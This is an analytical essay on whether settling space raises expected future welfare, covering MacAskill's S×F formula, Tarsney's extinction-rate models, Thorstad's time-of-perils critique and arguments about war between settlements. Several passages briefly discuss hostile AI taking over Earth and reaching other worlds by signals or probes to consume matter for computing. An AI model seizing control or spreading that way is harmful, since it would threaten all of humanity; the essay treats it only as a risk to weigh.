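If average welfare is so uncertain, improving it might matter more than adding years or worlds. MacAskill compares the two with a simple product:

V = S × F

S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. His illustrative figures are 80 per cent for S and, for F, 10 per cent of the value of the best future that humanity could realistically reach. V, the product of S and F, is then 8 per cent. Removing all risk of near-total loss this century would raise V to 10 per cent. Raising F to 100 per cent instead would raise V to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. Raising F to just 12.5 per cent would add as much to V as removing all the risk.

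MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think F is low because the value of a society may depend on many things, so that one serious mistake could remove most of it. If value were the product of five factors, such as how people treat digital minds and what they think makes a life go well, a society that scored 70 per cent on each would reach only 17 per cent of the possible value, though its citizens might be delighted with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also count staying small as a possible mistake, since a flourishing galaxy could hold billions of times as much value as one flourishing solar system. On the total view, then, settling space would help make a future great, provided that the settlers live well.

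Ng argues that one brain can experience only a limited amount of happiness, which would restrict how far better lives could replace extra ones. If the maximum is ten times the present average, improving the lives of a fixed population could multiply the total by ten at most, far less than filling the Solar System would. If genetic engineering raised the maximum a millionfold, better lives on Earth could add as much welfare as a million extra Earths at today's level.

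*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that MacAskill works with, gives a case in which preventing extinction conflicts with improving the future. Governments could remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from biological weapons by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian rule would make all later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Removing the risk adds 0.01 to the expected value and the authoritarian rule takes away 0.05, so forming the government would be a mistake.

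That example is aimed at people who follow Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which tells them to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. A critic replying to a forum post called *Against Maxipok* objects that Bostrom offered the rule only as a rule of thumb, so single counterexamples cannot refute it. That is fair, but a rule of thumb is useful only if exceptions are rare. Bostrom expected them to be rare because he thought futures would mostly be either very good or very bad, since any decent civilisation would gradually improve until it was close to ideal. Forethought doubts this because a permanent dictator, for example, might never learn what is good or might not care.

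*The case for trying to make good futures better*, a 2026 forum post, ranks this work above reducing existential risk. MacAskill puts the two in the same range because nobody knows how to improve the far future reliably, which is the main weakness of the case. A potential gain 36 times larger is no more worth pursuing than the smaller one if efforts to achieve it are 36 times less effective.

MacAskill's series is mostly about making good futures better, but the same formula gives a stronger case for raising F if F might be negative. If F is −10 per cent, raising S from 80 to 100 per cent lowers V from −8 to −10 per cent, whereas raising F increases V whatever the sign of F. People who are unsure whether average welfare will be positive or negative therefore have more reason to work on the quality of the future than on its length or size.

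They also have a reason to delay settlement until they understand its effects better. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, because the first claims could permanently fix who controls them. At Ng's extinction rate of 0.01 per cent a year, a 50-year delay would reduce the chance that anyone survives to settle space by only half a per cent, compared with 11 per cent at an extinction rate of 20 per cent a century. In the first example, a delay that raised the chance of a good future from 55 to 60 per cent would double the expected average, which would far outweigh either loss.

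## How the answer depends on the yearly risk of extinction

If future lives are good on average, the gain from settlement depends mostly on the extinction rate. The most direct published test of this is Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), which compares a future where people stay on Earth with one where they spread from star to star, at extinction rates from 10 per cent a year down to zero.

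Longtermists hold that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future, and critics reply that nobody can predict such effects. Tarsney therefore asked whether a charity with $1 million would do more good by paying for public health now or by reducing the risk of a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. To answer this, he had to estimate how much welfare the future holds, and we can also use his estimates to work out how much space settlement adds.

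### The two models

In the steady state model, people never leave Earth and the population stays the same. The expected value of the catastrophe project is

EV = p × v_e × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from 0 to T

where p is the amount by which the project raises the chance that civilisation exists 1,000 years from now, v_e is the welfare produced on Earth each year, and T is the time limit. The integral is the life expectancy up to a limit, as in the earlier calculations.

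In the cubic growth model, ships leave for other stars, and the expected value is

EV = p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt, from 0 to T

where v_s is the welfare produced each year around an average settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars that settlers have reached by time t. In both models the clock starts 1,000 years from now, which is also when the first ships leave. Tarsney uses these values:

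- Earth has 6 billion people, and each year of a healthy, happy life counts as one unit of welfare.
- An average star supports 300 million people. He calls this figure "more than a little arbitrary", but it allows for the many stars without a good planet.
- Settlement spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light.
- The Milky Way has 200 billion stars, spread evenly through a sphere reaching 130,000 light-years from Earth. Beyond that, stars are about 76,000 times sparser.
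- The time limit is 500 million years on Earth and 100 trillion years with settlement.

Inside the Milky Way, these values give n(t) = 9.2 × 10^−8 × t³. Six hundred years after the first ships leave, settlers have reached 20 stars and are as numerous as the people on Earth.

Tarsney keeps r constant in both models because, much as Ng argues, new dangers may replace the old ones. A constant rate is also a harder test than a falling one for a project whose benefits lie far in the future.

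### How much settlement adds

Both formulas multiply the welfare of the future by the same p, so p cancels when one result is divided by the other. This removes the project from the comparison, along with every guess about how well the charity spends its money, and leaves only the gain from settlement. The table shows the expected total in years of good life, calculated by dividing Tarsney's published results by p.

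| Extinction rate per year | Earth only | With settlement | Gain | 99% of the settled total arrives within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 × 10^11 | 6.2 × 10^11 | 1.03 times | 540 years |
| 0.1% | 6 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 29 times | 10,000 years |
| 0.01% | 6 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 28,000 times | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 28 million times | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 6 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4 billion times | 5.6 million years |
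| 1 in 10 million | 6 × 10^16 | 7.3 × 10^26 | 12 billion times | 83 million years |
| 1 in 100 million | 6 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 380 billion times | 1 billion years |

If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, humanity's life expectancy is a century. In that time settlers would travel about 10 light-years and reach almost nothing. The gain from space colonisation is large at the Stern Review's 0.1 per cent and enormous at Ng's 0.01 per cent. Either way, nearly all of the welfare arrives within 100,000 years, before the Sun becomes a threat. Tarsney concludes that people who care about the far future may have reason to think in thousands or millions of years, but not in billions or trillions.

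The 2020 draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* gives the same gains as the published version, within rounding, for rates down to 1 in 10 million. Tarsney changed the unit of value between the two versions, but this does not affect the gains because they are ratios. At 1 in 100 million, the draft implies a 3.7-trillion-fold gain, ten times the published figure. The draft's calculation uses ten times as many stars in the local supercluster as the 200 trillion given in its text, an error the published version corrects.

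The results become unreliable at still lower yearly risks. Settlers would need 550 million years to fill the supercluster, and the model then has them continue into emptier space while assuming that stars are just as common there. If settlement stopped at the supercluster's edge, the settled total would be less than a tenth lower at a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million, but only about one-fiftieth as large at 1 in a billion. Tarsney accepts the error because it cannot change which project comes out ahead.

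### Why a small change in the rate matters so much

When the extinction rate falls to a tenth of its value, humanity lasts ten times as long on average, so settlers travel ten times as far and reach 1,000 times as many stars. The total is the number of people multiplied by how long they last, so it rises 10,000-fold. With settlement, the total therefore varies roughly as 1/r⁴, the same fourth power as in Ng's integral for a population growing with the cube of time.

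The total on Earth varies only as 1/r, so the gain from settlement varies as 1/r³. A star supports a twentieth as many people as Earth does, which gives

gain = 1 + 0.05 × 9.2 × 10^−8 × 6/r³ ≈ 1 + 2.8 × 10^−8/r³

This formula matches the table for rates down to 1 in 100,000. Settlement doubles the total when r is about 0.3 per cent a year, which gives humanity a life expectancy of roughly 330 years after the ships leave.

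Below a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the expected total with space settlement rises less steeply for a while, because settlers reach the far edge of the Milky Way after 1.3 million years. Lowering the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million multiplies that total by only about 30, because people spend most of the extra time around stars they have already settled. The steep rise resumes at lower risks, once distant galaxies add more to the total than our own.

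Within the Milky Way, the gain from settlement depends on s/r, the speed of settlement divided by the yearly extinction rate. This is the distance settlers cover in the expected time before extinction. Settling ten times more slowly therefore reduces the gain as much as a tenfold rise in the extinction rate. Tarsney admits that his assumed speed, a tenth of the speed of light, is one of his less cautious choices, and mentions that the Voyager 1 probe is leaving the Solar System at 0.0057 per cent of the speed of light. If settlement spread at Voyager 1's speed, it would double the total only at extinction rates below about 1 in 580,000 a year.

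The number of people per star matters less. If it were 3 million instead of 300 million, the gain at a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent would still be about 280 times. Tarsney also considers Bostrom's figure of 10^25 digital people powered by each star, which multiplies the settled total by about 3 × 10^16. But the Sun could power as many, so much of that increase would be possible without leaving the Solar System. If the Solar System held as many people as each settled star, the gain from settling other stars would be 20 times larger than in the table. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it would still be only about 55 per cent.

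### What a longer stay on Earth is worth

The steady state model's time limit of 500 million years is low compared with the estimates in the climate studies described earlier, most of which are that plants will survive at least another billion years. Tarsney chose the limit to be cautious, but he doubts that people who had survived that long would die out because they failed to move to Mars or the moons of Jupiter and Saturn. He therefore also tried a limit of 5 billion years, the point at which the Sun will leave its present stage. The longer limit makes almost no difference unless the extinction rate is below 1 in 100 million a year.

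If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million, humanity's life expectancy rises from 99.3 million years to 100 million. At a risk of 1 in a billion it increases by a factor of 2.5, and at 1 in 10 billion by a factor of about 8. It increases by the full factor of ten only if there is no risk of extinction.

Settlement gives a much larger gain because it provides room for more people as well as more time. Even if every settled star stopped shining after 500 million years, the gain would be practically unchanged at any yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10 million or above, because almost all of it is expected to come before then.

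Neither model has a separate term for non-solar energy, but it could affect the total through T or v_e. If people used it only to stay on Earth for longer, it would raise T, and the gain would be close to zero except at very low extinction rates. If they used it to support more people, it would raise v_e, and the total would rise in proportion at any extinction rate. A population of 500 billion, whose waste heat would warm the Earth by about 2 degrees, is 83 times Tarsney's 6 billion. A rise to that number at the start of the calculation would increase the total more than settlement would at any extinction rate above about 0.07 per cent a year. People would also have to want that many children and be able to feed them.

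### How long people wait before leaving

Tarsney counts from when the ships leave, so his figures leave out the chance that humanity dies out before then. At an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of dying out within the first thousand years is 63 per cent. Counting from today, and including welfare on Earth before the ships leave, reduces the gain from 29 times to 11 times.

A longer wait lowers the gain further. If settlement starts after t_l years, the welfare it adds is multiplied by e^(−r × t_l), the chance that humanity survives until then. The next table applies this to the published results, counting from today.

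| Extinction rate per year | Start in 1,000 years | Start in 10,000 years | Start in 100,000 years | Latest start that doubles the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 times | 1.001 times | no gain | 3,300 years |
| 0.01% | 25,000 times | 10,000 times | 2.3 times | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 27 million times | 25 million times | 10 million times | 1.7 million years |
| 1 in a million | 3.9 billion times | 3.9 billion times | 3.6 billion times | 22 million years |

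If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, waiting 10,000 years to settle space eliminates nearly all of the expected gain. If the risk is 1 in a million, the same wait reduces the gain by 1 per cent. People who think extinction is likely soon therefore have the strongest reason to care about when settlement begins. Those who think it very unlikely can wait for better technology or institutions with little loss.

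Tarsney calls the starting date fairly unimportant, which is true for the delay he tested. Starting another 500 years later reduces the settled total by 6.5 per cent at yearly extinction rates near 0.01 per cent, the range that interests him. Because the total varies inversely with the fourth power of the extinction rate r, a rate only 1.6 per cent lower would offset this loss.

### How quickly new worlds fill up

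The cubic growth model also counts each star as fully populated from the moment settlers arrive. Tarsney acknowledges this in an appendix to the draft and estimates that a slower start would lower the results by no more than a factor of 100. He suggests allowing for it by setting the starting date later, which treats each new world as empty until it is fully populated.

A thousand founders whose numbers grow by 1 per cent a year take about 1,270 years to become 300 million. If that time is treated as an additional delay, the welfare from other stars falls by 12 per cent at an extinction rate of 0.01 per cent a year, and by 72 per cent at 0.1 per cent. At the higher rate, the gain counted from today falls from 11 times to about 4 times. If numbers grew by only 0.1 per cent a year, reaching 300 million would take 12,600 years, and most of the welfare from other stars would be lost even at the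 lower extinction rate.

This is too pessimistic, since a half-empty world still has people on it. The model also averages the Milky Way's stars over a huge, mostly empty sphere, which puts only one star within 22 light-years of Earth, although the nearest is actually 4.2 light-years away. The first settlers would have more destinations than in the model.

The model also assumes, more seriously, that new worlds fill up. Thorstad points out that people have stopped having as many children as they can support, and this would apply to settlers around every star in the model. If settled worlds had the low birth rates of rich countries today, their populations would shrink, and settlers would have little reason to move on.

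### Replacement by another civilisation

In Tarsney's models, r is the rate of all events that would cancel the effect of the charity's project, including human extinction and the arrival of a new civilisation. Suppose the project saves humanity from a plague. Without the project, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth a million years later, or aliens might have settled the region. If so, the project's benefit lasts only until that point, provided the newcomers' lives would be about as good as ours, because from then on there would have been a civilisation anyway.

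He puts the combined rate of such replacements at no more than 1 in a million a year. This figure is hugely uncertain because plausible estimates of how often intelligent life arises in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. Scientists also have very little evidence about how easily a species with ordinary mammalian intelligence could evolve into something like humans.

How bad extinction would be depends greatly on what, if anything, would replace humanity. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* lists other animals on Earth, extraterrestrials and uncontrolled AI as possible successors, and warns that they might settle space in a worse way than people would. Their welfare doesn't count towards total human welfare, however, so r should include only events that end humanity. This r may be lower than Tarsney's, which would make the gain from settlement larger.

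The correction is small when the extinction rate is high. If that rate is 0.01 per cent a year and replacement adds 1 in a million, Tarsney's r is 1 per cent too high for this purpose, which makes the settled total about 4 per cent too low. The correction matters more at low rates. If his r is 1 in a million and nine-tenths of it is replacement, the extinction rate is only 1 in 10 million, and the gain is a factor of 12 billion rather than 4 billion.

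Aliens could also reduce the total by reaching many of the stars first, because human settlers would then run out of room sooner. Neither model includes this possibility.

### When the long-term project wins

Tarsney's thresholds depend on the charity's project as well as on the future. He assumes that $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life, and the catastrophe project has to beat that figure.

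To estimate p, he supposes that if everybody on Earth worked only on survival for the next thousand years, they would raise the chance of surviving that long by at least 1 percentage point. Five billion workers would put in about 10^16 hours over that time, and $1 million buys 20,000 of them. If every hour helps equally, p is 2 × 10^−14, or 1 in 50 trillion. He considers this far too low, because the earliest efforts should achieve the most. Other published estimates he cites imply values up to 1 in 10 million.

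| Version | Health spending to beat | Threshold with settlement | Threshold without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | 3,000 healthy years | 0.0182% a year | 0.000004% a year |
| Published, 2023 | 10,000 healthy years | 0.0135% a year | 0.0000012% a year |

The catastrophe project has the higher expected value if the yearly extinction rate is below the threshold. Tarsney raised the standard of comparison by replacing cash payments to poor families with the more effective health programme. This cut the threshold without settlement by more than two-thirds, but the threshold with settlement by only a quarter. With settlement, the project's expected value is roughly proportional to the inverse fourth power of the extinction rate, so a small fall in the rate is enough to meet a much higher standard.

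At Ng's extinction rate of 0.01 per cent a year, the project is worth 3.3 times as much as the health programme if people settle the stars, and about one eight-thousandth as much if they don't. Somebody who accepts that rate and Tarsney's p would therefore have to decide whether settlement will happen before choosing where to give. But Tarsney calculates that if p were 1 in 10 billion and the Solar System produced 100 times as much welfare as today, the project would be worth more than the health programme without any interstellar settlement, at extinction rates up to 0.6 per cent a year.

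In a 2022 critique of the paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that the model assumes the hardest part, which is making the project's effect last a thousand years. It defines p as the change in the chance that civilisation exists in a thousand years, and r reduces the effect only after that. Forecasters do little better than chance beyond a few years, and the benefit might fade without any dramatic event. For example, a campaign that taught one generation of leaders to avoid nuclear war might have no influence on the next.

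The objection is fair, but it can only lower p, so it does not change the gain from settlement. If the project were 10,000 times less effective, the threshold with settlement would drop only by a factor of ten, to 0.00135 per cent a year. Without settlement, a project more than six times less effective could not come out ahead even at an extinction rate of zero, because total welfare over Earth's 500 million years would be too small.

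### The effect of small chances of a very safe future

The true extinction rate is unknown, so an expected total has to average over the possible rates. Because the total depends so steeply on r with settlement, the lowest rates have even more weight in this average than they had on Earth alone. If the Stern Review's 0.1 per cent and Ng's 0.01 per cent are equally likely, averaging the totals for the two rates shows that settlement multiplies the expected total by about 25,000, close to the figure for Ng's rate alone. Averaging the two rates first would give a factor of about 170.

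Tarsney sets minimum probabilities that he thinks any reasonable person should accept, rather than estimating how likely each value is. He gives space settlement a 1 in 1,000 chance. If it happens, he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million or less, a 1 in 100 chance to settlers moving at 80 per cent of the speed of light or faster, and a 1 in a million chance to 10^25 digital people per star. He assigns the remaining probability to a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent and to people staying on Earth.

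| Favourable assumption, besides settlement | Combined chance | Value of the project, where the health programme = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 |
| Fast ships | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000014 |
| Low extinction rate | 1 in a million | 47 |
| Digital people | 1 in a billion | 1,110 |
| All of them | 1 in 100 trillion | 160 billion |

Settlement, alone or with fast ships, achieves almost nothing at a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, because too few people survive to benefit. A one-in-a-million chance that people both settle the stars and become very safe from extinction is enough to make the project 47 times better than the health programme. The draft gave higher values for the assumptions taken singly, including 3.8 million for digital people, but a lower value for all of them together. Both published values that include digital people are about ten times too low for 10^25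 per star, because Tarsney's conversion into his unit of value drops a factor of ten.

If the yearly risk of extinction on Earth is 0.1 per cent, the same one-in-a-million chance multiplies expected human welfare by about 4 million, and even a chance of 1 in 4 trillion would double it. Anyone who says that settlement cannot noticeably change the expected total must therefore be more than 99.9999999999 per cent sure that this combination will not happen. Tarsney considers such confidence unreasonable, although a reviewer of his paper suggested that the chance of digital people on that scale, or of very fast ships, might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney himself is uneasy about letting such remote possibilities decide what people do.

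His minimum probabilities cover only favourable surprises. In a footnote, he assumes that average welfare around other stars, excluding the best case of 10^25 happy digital people, is not negative. Friedman and colleagues object that this assumption is too important to leave unexplained, since a star could just as well power 10^25 miserable minds. If that outcome were more than 3 × 10^−17 times as likely as a star with 300 million contented people, the average excluding the best case would be negative. Friedman and colleagues do not think the assumption changes the paper's conclusion, because the best futures may well outweigh the worst. But that depends on how likely each is. A low extinction rate does not settle this, because it would make a miserable civilisation last as long as a happy one.

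## Whether living on many worlds lowers the risk of extinction

If settlement lowered the extinction rate, it could raise the expected total of future welfare even though the present danger is high. People who hope for this usually accept the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

### A dangerous period followed by a safe one

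The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea in the 1990s. He imagined civilisations on many planets inventing the means to destroy themselves, after which some learn to control their inventions and the rest die out. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad turns this into a formula. The extinction rate is r per century for N centuries, then falls to a lower rate r_l and stays there. If every century is worth v, the expected value of the future is

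V = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − r_l)/r_l

The first part is the value of a future in which the danger never ends, multiplied by the chance that humanity fails to get through the dangerous period. The second is the value of a safe future, multiplied by the chance of reaching it. The table gives V as a multiple of the present century's value, assuming a risk of 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period.

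| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 65 | 641 | 6,401 |
| 5 centuries | 35 | 330 | 3,279 |
| 10 centuries | 14 | 111 | 1,077 |
| 20 centuries | 5 | 15 | 119 |
| 50 centuries | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

If the danger never ended, the future would be worth 4 times the present century, and a safe period that begins after 50 centuries would add almost nothing to that. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, it makes sense to make a great effort to survive it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left.

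The later extinction risk also has to be extremely low. Even a risk of 0.01 per cent a century gives humanity a life expectancy of only a million years, about a thousandth of the time that the Earth should stay habitable. The limit set by the Sun starts to matter when the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million a century, which is 2 million times lower than 20 per cent.

Sagan hoped that greater wisdom would make the risk fall this far, but Thorstad thinks the likely improvements are too modest. Some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so a united world would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as they do, and at most 20 times as much reason to protect them.

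Wealth might also lower the risk of extinction. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and extra consumption is worth less to them. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, while the dangers people fear most come from new technology. Thorstad also doubts the remaining proposal, that settling other worlds would lower the risk.

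### How much danger settlement would remove

Asteroids and supervolcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, so Thorstad agrees that settlement would protect humanity from nearly all natural dangers. But by Ord's estimates, natural dangers make up less than a thousandth of the total risk. Settlement might also protect people from climate change, which Ord puts at a 1 in 1,000 risk this century. Removing both the natural and climate risks would lower the total risk this century from 16.67 to 16.56 per cent. If every later century carried the same risk, this reduction would raise humanity's life expectancy from 600 years to 604.

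Most of the risk in Ord's total comes from engineered disease and from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Thorstad suspects that people who could make a plague that killed everyone on Earth could also get it to Mars, and doubts that a few colonists there could hold out against an AI system that had taken over the Earth.

Distance would better protect settlements around different stars. Ćirković points out that people light-years away would have years to prepare for a spreading disaster. Thorstad accepts this but replies that people will not spread that far for thousands of years, which is too late to end a short time of perils.

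### A model of many settlements

A simple model separates the dangers that space settlement removes from those it leaves. Suppose humanity has n settlements, including Earth. Each century, a shared catastrophe destroys all of them with probability c, however far apart they are. Otherwise, each settlement fails with probability h, independently of the others. If at least one survives, its people rebuild the rest before the next century begins.

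Humanity then dies out in any given century with probability c + (1 − c)h^n, so its life expectancy in centuries is

1/(c + (1 − c)h^n)

The next table uses h = 10 per cent.

| Shared risk per century (c) | One settlement | Two | Three | Ten | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 100 | 999 | 999,900 | 1 million |

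If the shared risk is 1 per cent a century, a second settlement makes humanity's life expectancy more than five times as long, and a third nearly doubles it again. Further settlements add little, and no number of them can raise life expectancy above 100 centuries, because the limit is always 1/c, where c is the shared risk per century. Settlement can therefore produce the very low extinction rate that the time of perils hypothesis requires only if shared catastrophes are already that rare.

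Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 this century. If that risk threatens every settlement equally, and every other risk is confined to one settlement, even an unlimited number of settlements would raise humanity's life expectancy only from 600 years to 1,000. But if the danger from AI turns out to be temporary, the shared risk, c, could fall a lot, and settlement would then be much more valuable.

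The model's results also depend heavily on lost settlements being refounded. At a shared risk of 1 per cent, two settlements would last 30 centuries on average instead of 50 if replacing a lost one took a century longer. If shared catastrophes were impossible, ten settlements would last 10 billion centuries with refounding but only about 28 without it.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), an astronomy paper on looking for alien civilisations, similarly states that for a civilisation to expand, its settlements must usually send out successful colony ships more often than they die. This condition may be hard to meet between stars. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), which models how settlements spread through a galaxy, suggests that the cost and long travel times could leave each settlement fairly isolated and unwilling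 to keep paying for new ones.

Dividing people among more colonies also creates more places where catastrophes can happen. *Colonization and Collapse* (2015) tests this with a mathematical model in which each colony has its own catastrophes, so ten colonies suffer ten times as many as one. In the model, a population still survives more easily in many small colonies than in a single large one, because each colony is another chance to recover. But this result depends on catastrophes striking each colony independently, which is disputed.

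### Which dangers are shared

Whether a danger is shared often depends on how far apart the settlements are.

| Danger | Settlements around one star | Settlements around different stars |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or supervolcano | local | local |
| Nuclear war | local, unless the settlements fight one another | probably local |
| Engineered disease | can travel by ship | probably local |
| Nearby supernova or burst of gamma rays | shared by unshielded settlements | local once they are far enough apart |
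| Hostile AI | probably shared | disputed |
| Vacuum decay | shared | shared |

According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search*, settling a nearby star removes the danger from war between planets and from a catastrophe involving the Sun. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts remain a threat to everyone until people occupy a large part of the galaxy. Shielding might help sooner. The engineer Kenneth Roy argues that a heavily shielded space habitat could survive a gamma-ray burst better than a planet because the habitat has no ozone layer to lose.

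Vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space that Newberry allowed for in his estimate, would spread at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming, and the only safe settlements would be in galaxies that the expansion of the universe had already carried out of its reach. It also seems to be very rare in nature. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* puts the rate of such natural catastrophes below about one in a billion years, because if they were common, nearly all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours, on planets that formed before the Earth. That is less than 1 in 10 million a century, which is low enough for a later time limit to matter, and any higher value of c would have to come from what people do.

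### Whether hostile AI would reach everyone

Ord considers the risks from hostile AI and vacuum decay almost completely shared between worlds, and those from disease, war and tyranny only partly so. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, accepts this for vacuum decay but not for AI. A hostile AI could send itself to another world as a signal, but somebody there would have to receive it. Some settlers will leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to protect humanity, and may refuse all contact. They might also have their own AI to block outside messages. If there are enough settlements, only a minority need to survive for humanity to have a long future.

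Rendall also notes that Thorstad explicitly sets aside the effects of AI. A friendly AI that suppressed the other dangers would lower the shared risk far more than settlement could, and settlement would then remove the remaining local risk.

One weakness is that an attack does not require a radio receiver. A commenter on Rendall's essay points out that an automated probe is much easier to send than a human colony, and that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall replies that defenders would see a probe coming, and that an AI would need an odd motive to hunt down distant hermits. But an AI that wanted to use all available matter for computing would have the same reason to take Pluto as to take a remote island on Earth.

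Rendall also suggests that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology, or after a disaster returned them to Stone Age conditions. They could do so only on a planet with breathable air and food, because people who lost their technology on Mars or in a space habitat would soon suffocate.

Another drawback of isolation is that settlements cannot rescue one another. With the same 10 per cent risk per century, no shared catastrophes and no refounding, the last of a million settlements would survive for only about 137 centuries on average, since each tenfold increase in their number adds some 22 centuries. Rendall's argument is much stronger if some settlements are far safer than others. If just ten had a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, the last of them would survive for about 29,000 centuries on average. So having many isolated settlements helps mainly by making it more likely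 that a few are very safe.

### New dangers from war between settlements

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space settlement would make extinction more likely. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he predicts that independent worlds would form an anarchy prone to total war, and warns that people able to move asteroids could turn them into "planetoid bombs". He also warns of totalitarian rule, weaker restraints on hazardous technology, and the division of humanity into separate species. Bowen, reviewing the book, expects settlers to spread nuclear weapons and mutual deterrence across the Solar System.

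Torres reaches a similar conclusion in a 2018 essay for *Nautilus*. Once settlers had grown too different to trust one another, each world would arm itself, and its neighbours would see its defences as preparations for attack. A distant government could not step in, because a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581 d, a possible planet 20 light-years away.

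Deterrence would not work well either, because a world with thousands of possible enemies might not know which one had attacked it. Torres also imagines a suicidal cult using a particle accelerator to start vacuum decay. Torres therefore calls every second of delay in colonising space "immensely desirable" in the academic paper behind the essay, which Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) quotes.

In the model, this argument makes c rise with the number of settlements. If each settlement has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of starting a catastrophe that kills everybody, and the local risk stays at 10 per cent, humanity lasts about 10 centuries on average with one settlement, 250 with three, 100 with ten and 10.5 with a hundred. Three settlements give the longest survival on these figures.

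The result changes completely if weapons cannot reach everybody. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), a reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that they could not. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take the energy released by converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns, and at least 10 million years. In an interstellar war, defenders would have a great advantage in supplies and information. Plunder would also be pointless, because billions of undefended stars would remain even if people had settled 99 per cent of the galaxy.

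Ćirković also thinks that our descendants will have outgrown the aggression that natural selection gave us. This is the weakest part of his reply, because even peaceful people can fall into Torres's arms race if they distrust each other. Ćirković accepts that harmful ideas and self-copying software could spread between stars by radio, though he expects resistance to them to improve. His reply makes war seem less dangerous, but this concession supports Ord's view that some other dangers are shared between worlds.

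Settlements around different stars would be much safer from one another's weapons and other disasters than settlements on different planets, but they would also be harder to govern. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on past empires, that a government can function only if messages take no more than about three months to arrive. Mars is well within that limit, but even the nearest star is far outside it, so by that estimate no government could police settlements around different stars.

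Gottlieb answers several of Deudney's other points by comparing a settled future with an unsettled one. People will probably develop AI, nanotechnology and machine implants whether or not they go to space, and remote laboratories might make the research safer. Bases across the Solar System could also deflect dangerous asteroids sooner. The total risk from asteroids might then fall even if deliberate impacts became more likely, though Gottlieb concedes that hostile settlers might bombard the Earth. A critique of Deudney's list in The Space Review concluded that asteroids would make poor weapons.

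Large spaceships might make better weapons. Roy, who rejects much of Deudney's case, warns that a space shuttle flying at a tenth of the speed of light could kill a planet. This is an exaggeration, because a 100-tonne shuttle at that speed would carry about 4.5 × 10^19 joules, thousands of times less than the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. But a million-tonne colony ship at the same speed would carry 10,000 times as much as the shuttle, which is comparable with that asteroid. Any civilisation able to send large ships to the stars could therefore attack a planet with one.

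### What a self-sufficient settlement needs

A settlement that depends on supplies from Earth does not count as a second settlement in the model, because it would die soon after Earth did. According to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev 2026), an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an independent settlement would have to keep every essential material above its minimum stock without deliveries. Extra steel cannot make up for a missing sensor or catalyst, so the settlement lasts only until the first indispensable item runs out.

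Turyshev calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1 per cent a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of replacement and additional equipment per person each year. Making that equipment locally would raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, or 19.5 kilowatts per person, about eight times the world's present energy use per head. Limiting cosmic rays on Mars to a chosen safe dose would take about 6 tonnes of cover per square metre.

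Cheaper rockets would help with some of this. At the space shuttle's price of $54,500 per kilogram, lifting 1,800 tonnes of equipment into low orbit each year would cost about $98 billion. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket has cut the price by a factor of about 20, and the company's target for its larger Starship is $10 per kilogram, which would reduce the annual cost to $18 million. The equipment would still have to get from orbit to Mars, and cheaper deliveries would not make a settlement self-sufficient.

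Biology may be a bigger obstacle than transport. Nobody knows whether people can conceive, carry and raise healthy children in low gravity and high radiation. In one set of mouse experiments, the lowest gravity that preserved certain muscle functions was 67 per cent of Earth's, and Mars has 38 per cent. A rotating habitat could supply full gravity, but at two turns a minute it would need a radius of 224 metres.

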